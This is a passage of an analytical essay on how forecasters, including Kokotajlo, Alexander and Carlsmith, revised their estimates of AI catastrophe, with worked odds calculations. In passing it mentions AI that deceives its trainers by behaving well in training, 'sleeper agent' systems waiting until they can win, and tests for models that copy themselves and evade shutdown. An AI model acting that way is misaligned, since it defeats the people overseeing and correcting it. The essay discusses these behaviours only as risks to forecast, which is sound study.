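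The participant who went from 21% to 18% admitted mostly leaving regulation out of the original estimate. Recent events may have brought regulation to mind, but much of the change corrects that omission. It's also the easiest of the three to check later, because it depends on the EU and the US adopting rules that reduce the risk. If they don't, the estimate should go back up.

The fall from 60% to 30% is much harder to justify. The attention would have to be 3.5 times as likely in safe worlds as in doomed ones. If the participant had given such attention a 50% chance, then to be consistent they would have had to raise their estimate to 90% if it hadn't come. The participant said that the attention was only part of the reason, so something else presumably contributed, but the quoted explanation doesn't identify it.

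A fourth participant cited a better understanding of how often other species went extinct after humans appeared. Concerned participants often pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species had been disastrous for large mammals on most continents. One sceptic replied that nobody has ever tried to hunt down every last cockroach. The fourth participant presumably concluded that the extinction rate was lower than they had assumed. Of the recorded reasons, this one looks most like the result of studying an argument, and it has nothing to do with events in 2023.

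A fifth participant moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of one. This can lower a person's estimate of existential catastrophe even if they think a takeover is as likely as before. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that AI seizes power and at first assumes that everyone would then die. If they later decide that a third of those takeovers would leave many people alive, their estimate falls from 30% to 20%. The sixth participant gave no reason.

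These records are better than most because the participants explained changes made within a two-month period and didn't have to reconstruct them years later. But they were writing for opponents who might challenge them, which can lead people to give reasons that are easy to defend.

The other participants provide a rough check. All 22 lived through the same two months of publicity, yet five of the concerned participants didn't lower their estimates, and some sceptics raised theirs while others lowered them. Those who didn't change their estimates may have already expected governments to start paying attention, or may have doubted that attention would help. Still, a reaction strong enough to divide one informed person's odds by 3.5 should have had a visible effect on most of the others.

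Two months of debate changed few minds, which is less surprising given the results of other adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects on other subjects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and the remaining 41% or so gave more complicated answers.

### How much a crux is worth

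The participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, would change their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. They spent about ten minutes each on forecasts for 33 of these and about an hour on each of four questions.

For each question, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The organisers then used the averaging rule to calculate the probability of catastrophe if it didn't. A question has no value as a crux if the event wouldn't change the participant's risk estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* data, for instance, a sceptic called Eve (an alias) gives a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but her risk estimate is 3% whether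 or not it happens.

When the event does make a difference, the value of the crux is the amount by which the answer would reduce the person's uncertainty, on average. For a probability p, the measure of uncertainty is

−p log p − (1−p) log(1−p)

with logarithms to base 10. It behaves much like Augenblick and Rabin's p(1−p), but gives more weight to changes among very small probabilities. The organisers wanted that because they consider a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. They then compared each crux with the best possible one, which would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe happens. A crux worth 5% of the maximum removes a twentieth of the person's uncertainty on average.

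For the concerned group, the median value of each person's own best crux was 5.3% of the maximum. To show what that amounts to, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a hypothetical participant with an estimate of 25%. This person gives some event a 20% chance, and would drop to 6.2% if it happened. The estimate if it didn't happen follows from the averaging rule:

(25% − 0.2 × 6.2%) / 0.8 = 29.7%

The starting uncertainty is 0.2442. It would fall to 0.1009 if the event happened and rise to 0.2642 if it didn't, for a weighted average of 0.2315. The average reduction is 0.0127, or about 5% of the starting uncertainty.

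A 25% probability is odds of 0.333 and a 6.2% probability is odds of 0.066, so the good news divides the odds of catastrophe by about 5. That is justified only if the event has roughly a 25% chance of happening in worlds that avoid catastrophe and a 5% chance in worlds that don't. If the event doesn't happen, the odds of catastrophe rise by a factor of only about 1.27.

A factor of 5 is therefore a useful yardstick for other people's changes. A typical concerned participant could expect to cut their odds by roughly that much if the most informative question they had found got a good answer that had been unlikely. A good answer that was more likely to begin with can't lower the odds as much. A crux with a 50% chance would be about as informative to this person if it moved them from 25% to either 15% or 35%, and a fall from 25% to 15% divides the odds by only 1.9. So anyone who cuts their odds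 by a factor of 5 or more should be able to point to something they would have called improbable a year or two earlier, or to several independent pieces of good news.

The actual questions show what the concerned group thought could change their estimates that much. Each figure in the table is a separate median, so no row describes a single participant.

| Event by 2030 | Chance | Estimate if it happens | Value, as share of maximum |
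|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimates have halved | 20% | 6% | 2.4% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2.0% |
| A theoretical solution to alignment convinces most people who have studied it | 5% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Testers find that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1.4% |
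| The US government requires testing before AI systems go into use | 80% | 21% | 0% |

Only large events would have lowered the estimates by much. The question about models copying themselves referred to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. Some participants thought a positive result would bring the danger closer, while others thought it would show that testing works. A negative result, meaning more than seven years in which nobody catches a model with these abilities, would lower the concerned group's median estimate only from 25% to 22.8%, dividing the odds by about 1.13.

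That question also ranked first on a second measure, which is how much learning the answer would be expected to reduce the disagreement between a pair of opponents. For the median pair, the expected gap shrank from 22.7 points to 21.5. Most of the convergence would come from concerned participants lowering their estimates if the abilities did not appear, since the median sceptic gave them only a 1% chance of appearing.

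The sceptics' estimate of 0.1% left little uncertainty to remove, so all of their cruxes had little value in absolute terms. As a share of the maximum, though, their own best cruxes had a median value of 9.5%, higher than the concerned group's.

### Predicting one's own reaction

As a group, the concerned participants expected particular policies to make little difference. At the median, compulsory testing would not have changed their estimates, which would have been 20% if the government adopted a set of policies that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had proposed and about 23% if it didn't. Yet within the same two months, three of them lowered their estimates because of political attention, which falls well short of a law. Rosenberg and colleagues list this apparent inconsistency among the study's limitations.

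There are two ways to reconcile them. The three may not have been typical of the group. Most participants also seem to have answered the questions by considering what else would be true if the event had happened. For example, a government might pass a strict law in 2029 because AI had already done something alarming. The law would help, but the event that prompted it would be bad news. Attention in the spring of 2023 came without any such disaster, so it could be purely encouraging.

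But the forecasts also changed a lot when participants spent more time on them. One question asked about two separate events in which AI kills people, the second deadlier than the first. Concerned participants first spent ten minutes on it, and their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe after such events was 37%. When they returned to the question for about an hour, the median was 17%, which was below their starting forecast for catastrophe. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. It is still useful for people to say in advance what would change their minds, but answers produced in ten minutes deserve limited trust.

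### Other people's opinions as a crux

For each group, the most valuable question with an answer by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say that their estimates had halved. A fall from 25% to 6% on that news divides the odds by about 5, which almost exactly matches the yardstick. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance and would have raised their own estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it happened.

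Other questions also relied on opinion. A panel of experts chosen by the concerned team would have decided whether a theoretical solution to alignment existed. The sceptics' second most valuable question, about technology capable of causing human extinction, depended on what a panel of superforecasters would say in 2030.

Neither group gave much weight to the authorities the other side trusted. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question said they would not change their estimates if the alignment researchers became less worried. The concerned group would have given the superforecasters' views some weight, but much less than the researchers' views.

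Rosenberg and colleagues offer two explanations. People may simply defer to their social or intellectual peers, or they may treat their peers as a source of information. If a peer whose reasoning they trust has a different view by 2030, that peer has probably learned something surprising that would probably persuade them too. The organisers think the second explanation is more likely but leave separating the two to future work.

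The second explanation fits a question about 2030, since nobody in 2023 could know what evidence the researchers would have seen by then. One sceptic said his reaction to the alignment researchers would depend on why they had changed their minds, which is what someone who wants the information would say. Someone who had already read everything their peers had read would be showing deference if they lowered their estimate again on hearing that the peers had lowered theirs. The organisers could have tested for deference by asking participants for a second estimate, assuming they knew both the peers' new opinions and the evidence behind them. If peers matter only as a source of information, their opinions should add little once the evidence is known.

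The recorded reasons for the six falls don't include other people becoming less worried, perhaps because few of the people the participants trusted had changed their minds during those two months. But the participants were also reading each other's forecasts and explanations on a shared forum while six of the 11 in one group moved in the same direction, and people are poor at noticing that kind of influence.

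## Daniel Kokotajlo, 2023: from 85% to 70%

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on OpenAI's governance team when he lowered his estimate. He was already known as a forecaster, mainly for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario he published in 2021. He left OpenAI in April 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. In 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies build AI with general human-level ability by 2027 and AI takes over by 2030. About a million people visited its website in the first few weeks.

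His explanation for the 2023 change is only a few paragraphs long but more informative than most. He separated the news that surprised him from the news he had expected, and described the possible futures he had in mind.

### The two figures

Kokotajlo explained the change in a comment thread on an online forum. He had written that he thought AI doom was 70% likely, and that people who put it below about 20% were being very unreasonable. Someone replied that they seemed to remember his estimate being 85% a short while earlier, and asked why he now thought the chance of avoiding doom had doubled. The 85% comes from the questioner's memory, but it is probably right, since Kokotajlo explained why he had changed his mind without disputing it. He wrote his answer in May 2023 at the earliest, because he mentioned events from that month, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began warning about AI.

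He didn't define doom. Elsewhere in the thread he agreed that AI systems could plausibly leave people alive after taking over, but he thought a takeover would still be very bad in expectation. His 70% therefore seems to cover takeovers in general, not just extinction. Nothing he wrote suggests that he had changed what he meant by doom since giving the higher figure.

Kokotajlo began his answer by warning that his timelines (his forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive) were extremely well thought through compared with most people's, but that he felt "much more uncertain and unstable" about p(doom). Some of the fall may therefore be random variation. If each figure could easily have been five points higher or lower on another day, the underlying change might have been as small as 80% to 75%, which divides the odds by 1.3, or as large as 90% to 65%, which divides them by nearly 5.

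That instability is hard to reconcile with his view of people whose estimates are below 20%. Another participant objected that 70% and 20% are fairly close when measured in odds. They differ by a factor of 9.3, which is less than the gap between 90% and 99%. Kokotajlo agreed that odds were the right measure, but replied that things seemed to him likely to go badly by default, with a few unlikely ways for them to go well, and that he struggled to see how an informed person could have the opposite picture. Yet he had just divided his own odds by 2.4, and two and a half more reductions of that size would take him to 20%.

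### His reasons

Most of Kokotajlo's reasons were political. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had said publicly that they were worried. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had published an open letter asking companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had gone on a series of podcasts. Kokotajlo thought the letter and the podcasts were done incompetently, but the public and elites had received them better than he expected. The big AI companies, especially OpenAI, had repeatedly said that superintelligence might come soon, might kill everyone and needed regulation. He added that people inside OpenAI had pushed for more attention to these issues, which few readers of the thread could have known.

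Kokotajlo's remaining reason was some technical progress in alignment and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. In one example, researchers studied a network that steers a mouse towards cheese in a maze. They could make it largely ignore the cheese by subtracting a pattern called the "cheese vector" from its internal activity. Others had used similar patterns to change what a language model writes, or had looked in a model's internal activity for signs of whether it treats a statement as true. Kokotajlo said this work didn't come close to solving the problem, but it made him more optimistic that researchers weren't pursuing entirely the wrong ideas.

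Hinton's alarm made Kokotajlo less worried, while Carlsmith gives concerned experts signing letters and quitting their jobs as an example of unexpected evidence *for* AI risk. These reactions can both make sense, because an expert's warning is evidence about how dangerous the technology is and also makes governments more likely to act. Someone who puts the risk at 5% may learn a lot about the danger from Hinton. Kokotajlo was at 85% and had little left to learn about it, so the warning mattered to him mainly for its political effect.

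### The bad news he had expected

Other news from the same months could have raised his estimate. Many people were experimenting with AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model set itself tasks and work through them, and founding companies based on language models. Google DeepMind was apparently starting a very large project to build human-level AI. Kokotajlo thought all this was bad but said his own estimate already accounted for it. He had fully expected other big corporations to take notice and start racing. AI capabilities were also advancing almost exactly as *What 2026 Looks Like* had projected, and he described that scenario as leading to an AI takeover in 2027.

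Anyone who lowers a risk estimate by treating good news as surprising and bad news as expected deserves some suspicion. Kokotajlo's claim that AI capabilities advanced as he expected holds up, because he had published the forecast two years earlier. He cited no comparable forecast of the public reaction, so his claim that the reaction was better than he expected relies on his memory.

Progress on schedule should still have raised Kokotajlo's estimate a little, because it made a stall less likely, unless he had already nearly ruled one out. He said later in the thread that he had basically decided by 2021 that AI was very unlikely to hit a wall before reaching human level, which explains why rapid progress in 2023 barely affected his estimate.

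### How much each future had to change

Kokotajlo described his change of mind in terms of three futures. In the first, the big corporations insist that AI is safe and dismiss worried people as fanatics, and the government believes them until it is too late. He thought events were on track to rule this out. In the second, which he called the most likely bad future, the government regulates AI but the rules fail to gain significant time, perhaps because companies weaken them or because nobody wants to fall behind China. He thought this was still possible. In the third, good regulation prevents people from building the dangerous kinds of AI for years, which gives researchers time to make progress. He thought this had become somewhat more likely.

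He didn't say how likely he had previously thought each future was, but the totals of 85% and 70% limit what those probabilities could have been. The following calculation, which is not his, treats company denial as certainly fatal and assumes that the events of 2023 ruled it out completely.

Before the change, Kokotajlo gave all the good futures together a 15% probability. Ruling out company denial removes its share and increases everything else in proportion. For this alone to raise the good futures to 30%, company denial must have had a 50% probability, because 15/50 is 30%. But that would have left only 35% for all the other bad futures, so failed regulation could not have been the most likely bad future. For company denial to be no more likely than failed regulation, it could have had at most 42.5%, half of the 85% for all bad futures.

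Any smaller share means that the good futures must also have become more likely relative to the remaining bad ones. For example, if company denial accounted for 30%, removing it leaves 15% for the good futures and 55% for the other bad ones, which gives odds of 0.27. A 30% chance of a good outcome is odds of 0.43, about 1.6 times as high.

| Company denial, before | Good futures once it is ruled out | Further gain in odds needed to reach 30% |
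|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | none |
| 42.5% | 26% | 1.2 times |
| 30% | 21% | 1.6 times |
| 15% | 18% | 2.0 times |

Kokotajlo said only that events were "on track" to rule out company denial. If company denial had started with 30% of the weight and then lost half of that, the required gain would be 2.0, as in the last row.

To produce a gain of 1.6, his evidence would have to be 1.6 times as likely in worlds where things go well as in worlds where regulation fails. For example, a warm public reception might have an 80% chance in the first and a 50% chance in the second. That seems possible, since strict laws need broad support. The companies' statements are much weaker evidence, because a company can call for regulation and then lobby to weaken it. The political reasons are also all part of one wave of concern that followed GPT-4, so treating them as independent would be double counting.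 By his own account, the technical progress adds only a little.

His list can therefore support a fall to about 70% if he had given company denial a large share, roughly 30% or more. If he had never taken that future seriously, his reasons alone would have had to multiply the odds of a good outcome by 2.4, which seems more than they can support.

He also gave the sources of his remaining hope, which makes the test stricter. About two thirds of it was that people would coordinate to avoid building the dangerous kinds of AI for several years, which he gave a chance of about 20%. The other third, about 10% of his total probability, was that researchers would find a workable target for alignment, with honesty as the best bet. Suppose again that company denial had held 30% of his probability, and that only coordination became more likely relative to the bad futures. Coordination would have had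 to start at about 7%, and its likelihood relative to those futures would have had to rise by a factor of 2.2. Interpretability progress could have supplied part of that increase, but most of it would have had to come from political news that also fits a world where regulation fails.

The averaging rule gives another indication of how surprising the news was. Kokotajlo said he felt too uncertain to put doom at 90%. If he would also have gone no higher than 90% after a bad year, he must have given the good news at most a 25% chance beforehand, since a quarter of 70% plus three quarters of 90% makes 85%. He didn't say what chance he had given it.

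### A reader who became more pessimistic

Another participant in the thread replied that they also thought things were going better than their median prediction, but had been feeling even more pessimistic. On reflection, they thought their p(doom) had risen because, although the especially bad futures had become less likely, so had the especially good ones, on which much of their hope had rested.

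In one of these good futures, AI would hit a wall before it reached human level. In the other, people would handle the risk especially competently. By the spring of 2023, the leading companies in that second future would already have been speaking clearly about existential risk and trying seriously to avoid a race. Public discussion would have included fully worked-out proposals for regulation, and many people would have been taking less obvious dangers seriously as well as AI takeover. What actually happened fell well short of that. Kokotajlo answered that this made sense, and that he had basically decided by 2021 that both futures were very unlikely.

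An example with invented numbers shows how two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same events without either making a mistake.

| Possible future | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress stalls | 1% | 15% |
| People handle the risk exceptionally well from the start | 1% | 15% |
| A late, imperfect response succeeds | 13% | 10% |
| Companies deny the danger until it is too late | 40% | 20% |
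| Regulation arrives but fails | 45% | 40% |

The first person starts with a p(doom) of 85% and the second with 60%. If events rule out the first two futures and the fourth, the first person is left with 13% on futures without doom and 45% on futures with doom, which gives a p(doom) of 78%. The second is left with 10% and 40%, which gives 80%. The first estimate has fallen by 7 points and the second has risen by 20, so the two people now nearly agree.

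The other participant was not unusual. According to *AI #45*, an issue of an AI newsletter, as many estimates of p(doom) went up in 2023 as went down. Some people reacted strongly to events that Kokotajlo had already factored into his estimate. A commenter in the forum thread *How did LW update p(doom) after LLMs blew up* became more worried after seeing ChaosGPT, an autonomous agent based on a language model. They had been sceptical of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal, but considered ChaosGPT overwhelming evidence for it.

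Whether the events of 2023 supported a lower estimate depended on which futures a person had taken seriously beforehand. Kokotajlo's answer is convincing largely because he said which ones he had taken seriously.

### Mood, other people and well-behaved chatbots

A good mood probably doesn't explain the fall. Kokotajlo still thought the world was on "a default path to doom", he criticised the open letter even though he counted its reception as good news, and he hadn't lengthened his timelines. He didn't publish estimates of unrelated risks, which would have allowed a proper check.

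He also wasn't simply deferring to the experts he named. Hinton and Bengio had become more worried, so deferring to them would have kept his estimate high. Instead, he expected their statements to influence governments, much as three members of the 2023 expert panel did when they lowered their own estimates. The influence of his colleagues at OpenAI is harder to rule out. He saw them push for more attention to the danger, and working among people who took it seriously could have reassured him in ways he didn't notice.

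The good behaviour of language models doesn't appear to have contributed to Kokotajlo's lower estimate. His list doesn't mention it, and in another forum exchange he rejected an argument based on it. Someone whose p(doom) was at most 10% told him that training a model on human preferences from the beginning had solved a core problem of alignment, because the model became better aligned as it received more data. Kokotajlo didn't see why this method would avoid the usual problems, such as a model deceiving its trainers by behaving well during training.

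Kokotajlo wrote his explanation in reply to a question, some time after the change, so it deserves less trust than a note made on the day. But he named particular events soon after they happened, admitted that the estimate was unstable, and listed bad news as well as good. The political reaction probably lowered his number, and ordinary fluctuation probably accounts for some of the 15 points.

### His later estimates and the policy response

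Kokotajlo's public estimate was still 70% a year later, in June 2024, when the New York Times reported it as the probability that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He doesn't seem to have published a revised figure as of October 2026. He has sometimes described the outcome more narrowly. In an interview reported by gentic.news, he confirmed that his prediction meant human extinction, which is a stronger claim than he made in 2023, when he allowed that people might survive a takeover.

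eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reports that he pushed his timelines back, and that he thinks the delay creates a narrow window for action while the alignment problem remains unsolved. In the 2023 thread, he had written that he would be much more optimistic if he thought timelines were longer. By that standard, longer timelines were a reason to lower his p(doom), at least while he believed in them.

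Policy developments gave him a reason to raise his estimate. He had hoped for regulation that would stop people for years from building the dangerous kinds of AI. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks but doesn't stop them from building more capable ones. By October 2026, no major government had imposed the kind of lasting halt he had described. Events so far look more like the bad future he considered most likely, in which governments regulate but gain little time.

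His 2023 figures show how much his estimate depends on coordination. If coordination had become half as likely relative to every other future, his p(doom) would have risen from 70% to 78%. If he had ruled it out, his p(doom) would have risen to 87.5%, slightly above his original 85%. An unchanged 70% could mean that he still expects governments to act in time, or that longer timelines have offset a lower chance of coordination.

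## Scott Alexander, 2023: from 33% to between 20% and 25%

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, lowered his estimate in July 2023 because a large group of experts and superforecasters had given much lower ones. He said he thought their arguments were weak. The experiments on social influence suggest that people seldom notice how much other people's numbers influence them, so it is unusual for someone to give that influence as the reason. It is harder to say whether the forecasters deserved the weight he gave them.

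### His estimate in March 2023

Alexander gave his original estimate of about 33% in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). The estimate was for human extinction and had no deadline, though he suggested imagining AI as clever as a human genius in the 2030s and AI able to kill everyone in the 2040s. He admitted, "I go back and forth more than I can really justify", so a few points of any later change could be ordinary fluctuation.

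Alexander's hope depended on AI being able to help with alignment or defences before it could invent superweapons in secret. He thought an AI that could do the latter would have to be far cleverer than Einstein. Before it existed, people would have millions of AI systems about as clever as Einstein and at least partly cooperative, and could put them to work. The danger was that some of these systems might be what he called sleeper agents, which have the wrong goals but behave well until they can win. Alexander expected AI to become more capable and more single-minded gradually, which would leave time for the earlier systems to be useful.

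He also listed other people's estimates. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was at 2%, the philosopher William MacAskill at 3%, the median machine learning researcher in one survey at 5% to 10%, and Paul Christiano at 10% to 20%. The average person working on alignment was at about 30%, the forecaster Eli Lifland at 35%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky above 90%. So when Alexander settled on 33%, he already knew that several well-informed people were far less worried.

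### The tournament results

The estimates that led Alexander to lower his own came from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the results of which were published in July 2023. The 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, had finished forecasting by the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The organisers defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%.

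The organisers paid participants for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. This produced little agreement. The experts' median was about 12 times the superforecasters' at the start and about 8 times at the end. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side changed the other's views much. They suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, with little risk of soon being proved wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other participants were.

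Some participants doubted that there had been much debate. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one described slow feedback, hastily written notes and fading motivation, and another doubted that written comment threads suited such complex topics. A third commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who took part also weren't a neutral sample, since about 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

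### Why he lowered his estimate

Alexander first looked for reasons to dismiss the results. He didn't think the incentives had distorted them much, and he noted that both groups had given sensible answers where good historical data existed, as with natural pandemics. He gave more weight to the objection that the forecasts were out of date. The superforecasters had expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, but GPT-4 had cost $63 million, according to a leak. Still, most participants already expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that roughly matches humans across most kinds of work) by 2100 and disagreed about what would happen afterwards, so he didn't expect news of faster progress to change their answers much.

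He then described two ways to respond to such a disagreement. A person can report their inside view, the estimate they reach from their own model of the problem, or they can defer. Alexander wishes people who reject expert opinion on vaccines would trust the experts over their own intuition, and he felt it would be hypocritical to exempt himself.

The main reason Alexander didn't lower his estimate further was an account by Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters in the tournament. McCluskey had met nobody there with substantial expertise in machine learning, and many superforecasters had told him that recent AI progress was probably hype. One thought it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand causality. Alexander found it hard to respect an estimate after hearing arguments like these for it. He settled on 20% to 25%, which he described as the lowest his intuition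 would go.

A fall from 33% to 25% divides the odds by 1.5, and a fall to 20% divides them by 2. The tournament very probably caused the revision. Alexander revised his estimate in the post where he discussed the results, and an outsider wouldn't have guessed his explanation, "I think their arguments are bad, but I have moved towards them". The political reaction to GPT-4 might also have reassured him, as it did Kokotajlo, but he didn't mention it.

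### When deference is evidence

Another person's estimate is evidence only if it would probably have been different had the facts been different. If a forecaster gives 0.4% for every unprecedented disaster, that number tells you nothing about AI in particular. The tournament may have this problem, because participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Some of their disagreement about AI may therefore come from how likely they think disasters are in general.

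The argument from hypocrisy isn't evidence about AI. Doctors can point to trials in which vaccines worked, while nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. Even if ordinary people should trust doctors about vaccines, that doesn't show that superforecasters are reliable about AI. To the extent that Alexander lowered his estimate to avoid looking like someone who ignores experts, he was responding to social pressure, though he applied it to himself.

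Alexander could have given a better reason for lowering his estimate. Superforecasters may be good at weighing considerations even if they are bad at explaining how they do it. Carlsmith makes this point about his own dispute with them. He suspects that much of the disagreement is about how heavily to weigh arguments everyone already knows, and that successful forecasters have their greatest advantage there. If so, a superforecaster's estimate may be informative even when the written argument for it is weak.

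The averaging rule shows how surprising the results had to be to Alexander. The middle of his new range is 22.5%. If he would have gone up to 50% at most had the superforecasters turned out to be as worried as he was, then to be consistent he must have given the low result no more than a 62% chance beforehand. That is plausible because, although he knew of many low estimates, the forecaster on his March list was slightly more worried than he was.

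Alexander also considered a compromise: acting on the experts' view while continuing to publish his own, which would keep other people from double counting. Anyone who lowers an estimate because of the tournament, and then lowers it again because Alexander is now at 20% to 25%, has used the same evidence twice. He instead published the blended figure, which is an all-things-considered estimate, one that takes other people's views into account. He also said what his inside view had been, so a careful reader can separate the two.

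### How much weight he gave them

The simplest way to combine two estimates is a weighted average. If Alexander gave the forecasters a weight of w, then:

new estimate = (1 − w) × 33% + w × forecasters' estimate

If the forecasters' estimate is 5%, the highest figure Alexander thought the tournament could support, he would have to give it a weight of 13/28, or 46%, to lower his own estimate from 33% to 20%. The table gives the weights for the other cases, along with the weights for averaging log odds instead of probabilities, which treats a change from 1% to 0.1% as large.

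| Forecasters' estimate | Ordinary average: weight to reach 25% | To reach 20% | Log odds: weight to reach 25% | To reach 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 46% | 17% | 30% |
| 3% | 27% | 43% | 14% | 24% |
| 0.4% | 25% | 40% | 8% | 14% |

If his new estimate is treated as an ordinary weighted average, he gave them between a quarter and just under half of the total weight. If it is treated as an average of log odds, he gave them less than a third, and possibly under a tenth. The results differ because an ordinary average barely changes when a very small probability gets even smaller. The ordinary average of 33% and 0.4% is 16.7%, and replacing 0.4% with zero only lowers it to 16.5%. Averaging the log odds of 33% and 0.4% with equal weight gives 4.3%.

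Neither method is clearly correct. An ordinary average suits someone who thinks one side has roughly the right model of the problem but doesn't know which, while averaging log odds suits someone who thinks each side has part of the evidence. Alexander used no formula, but his position looks closer to the first, because he thought the superforecasters had missed something important but allowed a substantial chance that he had instead.

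### The forecasters' record since

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

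| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the other forecasters did. Together, the results favour the experts by a factor of perhaps 3 or 4. That is more reasonable than the factor of about 65 obtained by multiplying the four ratios, which involves double counting because all four results depended on how fast language models improved.

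Even so, these misses are only indirect evidence about the risk of extinction. After the tournament, the organisers asked the superforecasters to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070, and their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 rose only to 1%. Most of their optimism therefore came from what they thought would happen once AI had improved, rather than from their mistaken forecasts of how quickly it would.

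The misses also make little difference to Alexander's blended estimate. Giving 35% weight to the superforecasters' 0.4% would put him at 21.6%, and giving the same weight to the experts' 3% would put him at 22.5%. It matters more whether either group's forecasts deserved that much weight. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants didn't beat a simple rule of predicting no change, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-range risks. The most accurate quarter of participants was not reliably more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

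That finding removes the main reason for treating the superforecasters as a special authority on AI risk, but it doesn't support the worried side either, since its members weren't more accurate. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum post, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that had already found no good data on whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting. A weight of about a quarter still seems defensible because many thoughtful people disagree, but a weight near one half would require short-range skill to carry over.

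Some of the best forecasters are also more worried than the tournament's superforecasters. One commenter on the institute's announcement gave as examples the forecasting team Samotsvety, the website Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Alexander still respects forecasting, and in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (August 2026) he ranks Samotsvety above ordinary superforecasters. By that ranking, deferring to the best forecasters would not bring him all the way down to the superforecasters' 0.4%.

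The next large test comes in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%.

### Carlsmith's smaller concession

Joe Carlsmith faced a similar choice with more information. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had superforecasters review the 2021 report in which he put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. They estimated the probability of each step in his argument, assuming the earlier steps had happened, and many wrote out their reasons.

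| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant kind of AI becomes feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Aligning it is much harder than building a misaligned version that is still attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5% |
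| That counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' combined probability for the first three steps was twice Carlsmith's. For the last three steps, his combined probability was about 50 times theirs. Part of that difference comes from the last step, which is largely a moral judgment about whether a world run by AI would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith saw less reason to defer to forecasters on that question.

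The superforecasters' overall estimate also depends on how it is derived. They gave 1% when asked for the overall probability, but multiplying their medians for the six steps gives about 0.2%. Someone who wants to defer to them has to choose between the two figures.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat. The reviews he had read hadn't changed his mind much, and he had already allowed for some disagreement from thoughtful people. He was also unsure how far to trust raw numbers on long-range questions, where superforecasters have little track record. But he accepted that he had to lower his estimate at least a little. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried or more confident, then lower numbers had to have some effect the other way. He thought he would have expected the lower numbers beforehand, which limits how large that effect should be.

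Carlsmith treated the same evidence more carefully than Alexander did. Carlsmith asked himself what he had expected, and he didn't give hypocrisy as a reason. He didn't publish a revised figure with his response, though, so there is no way to calculate the weight he gave the superforecasters.

### Declining to count the result twice

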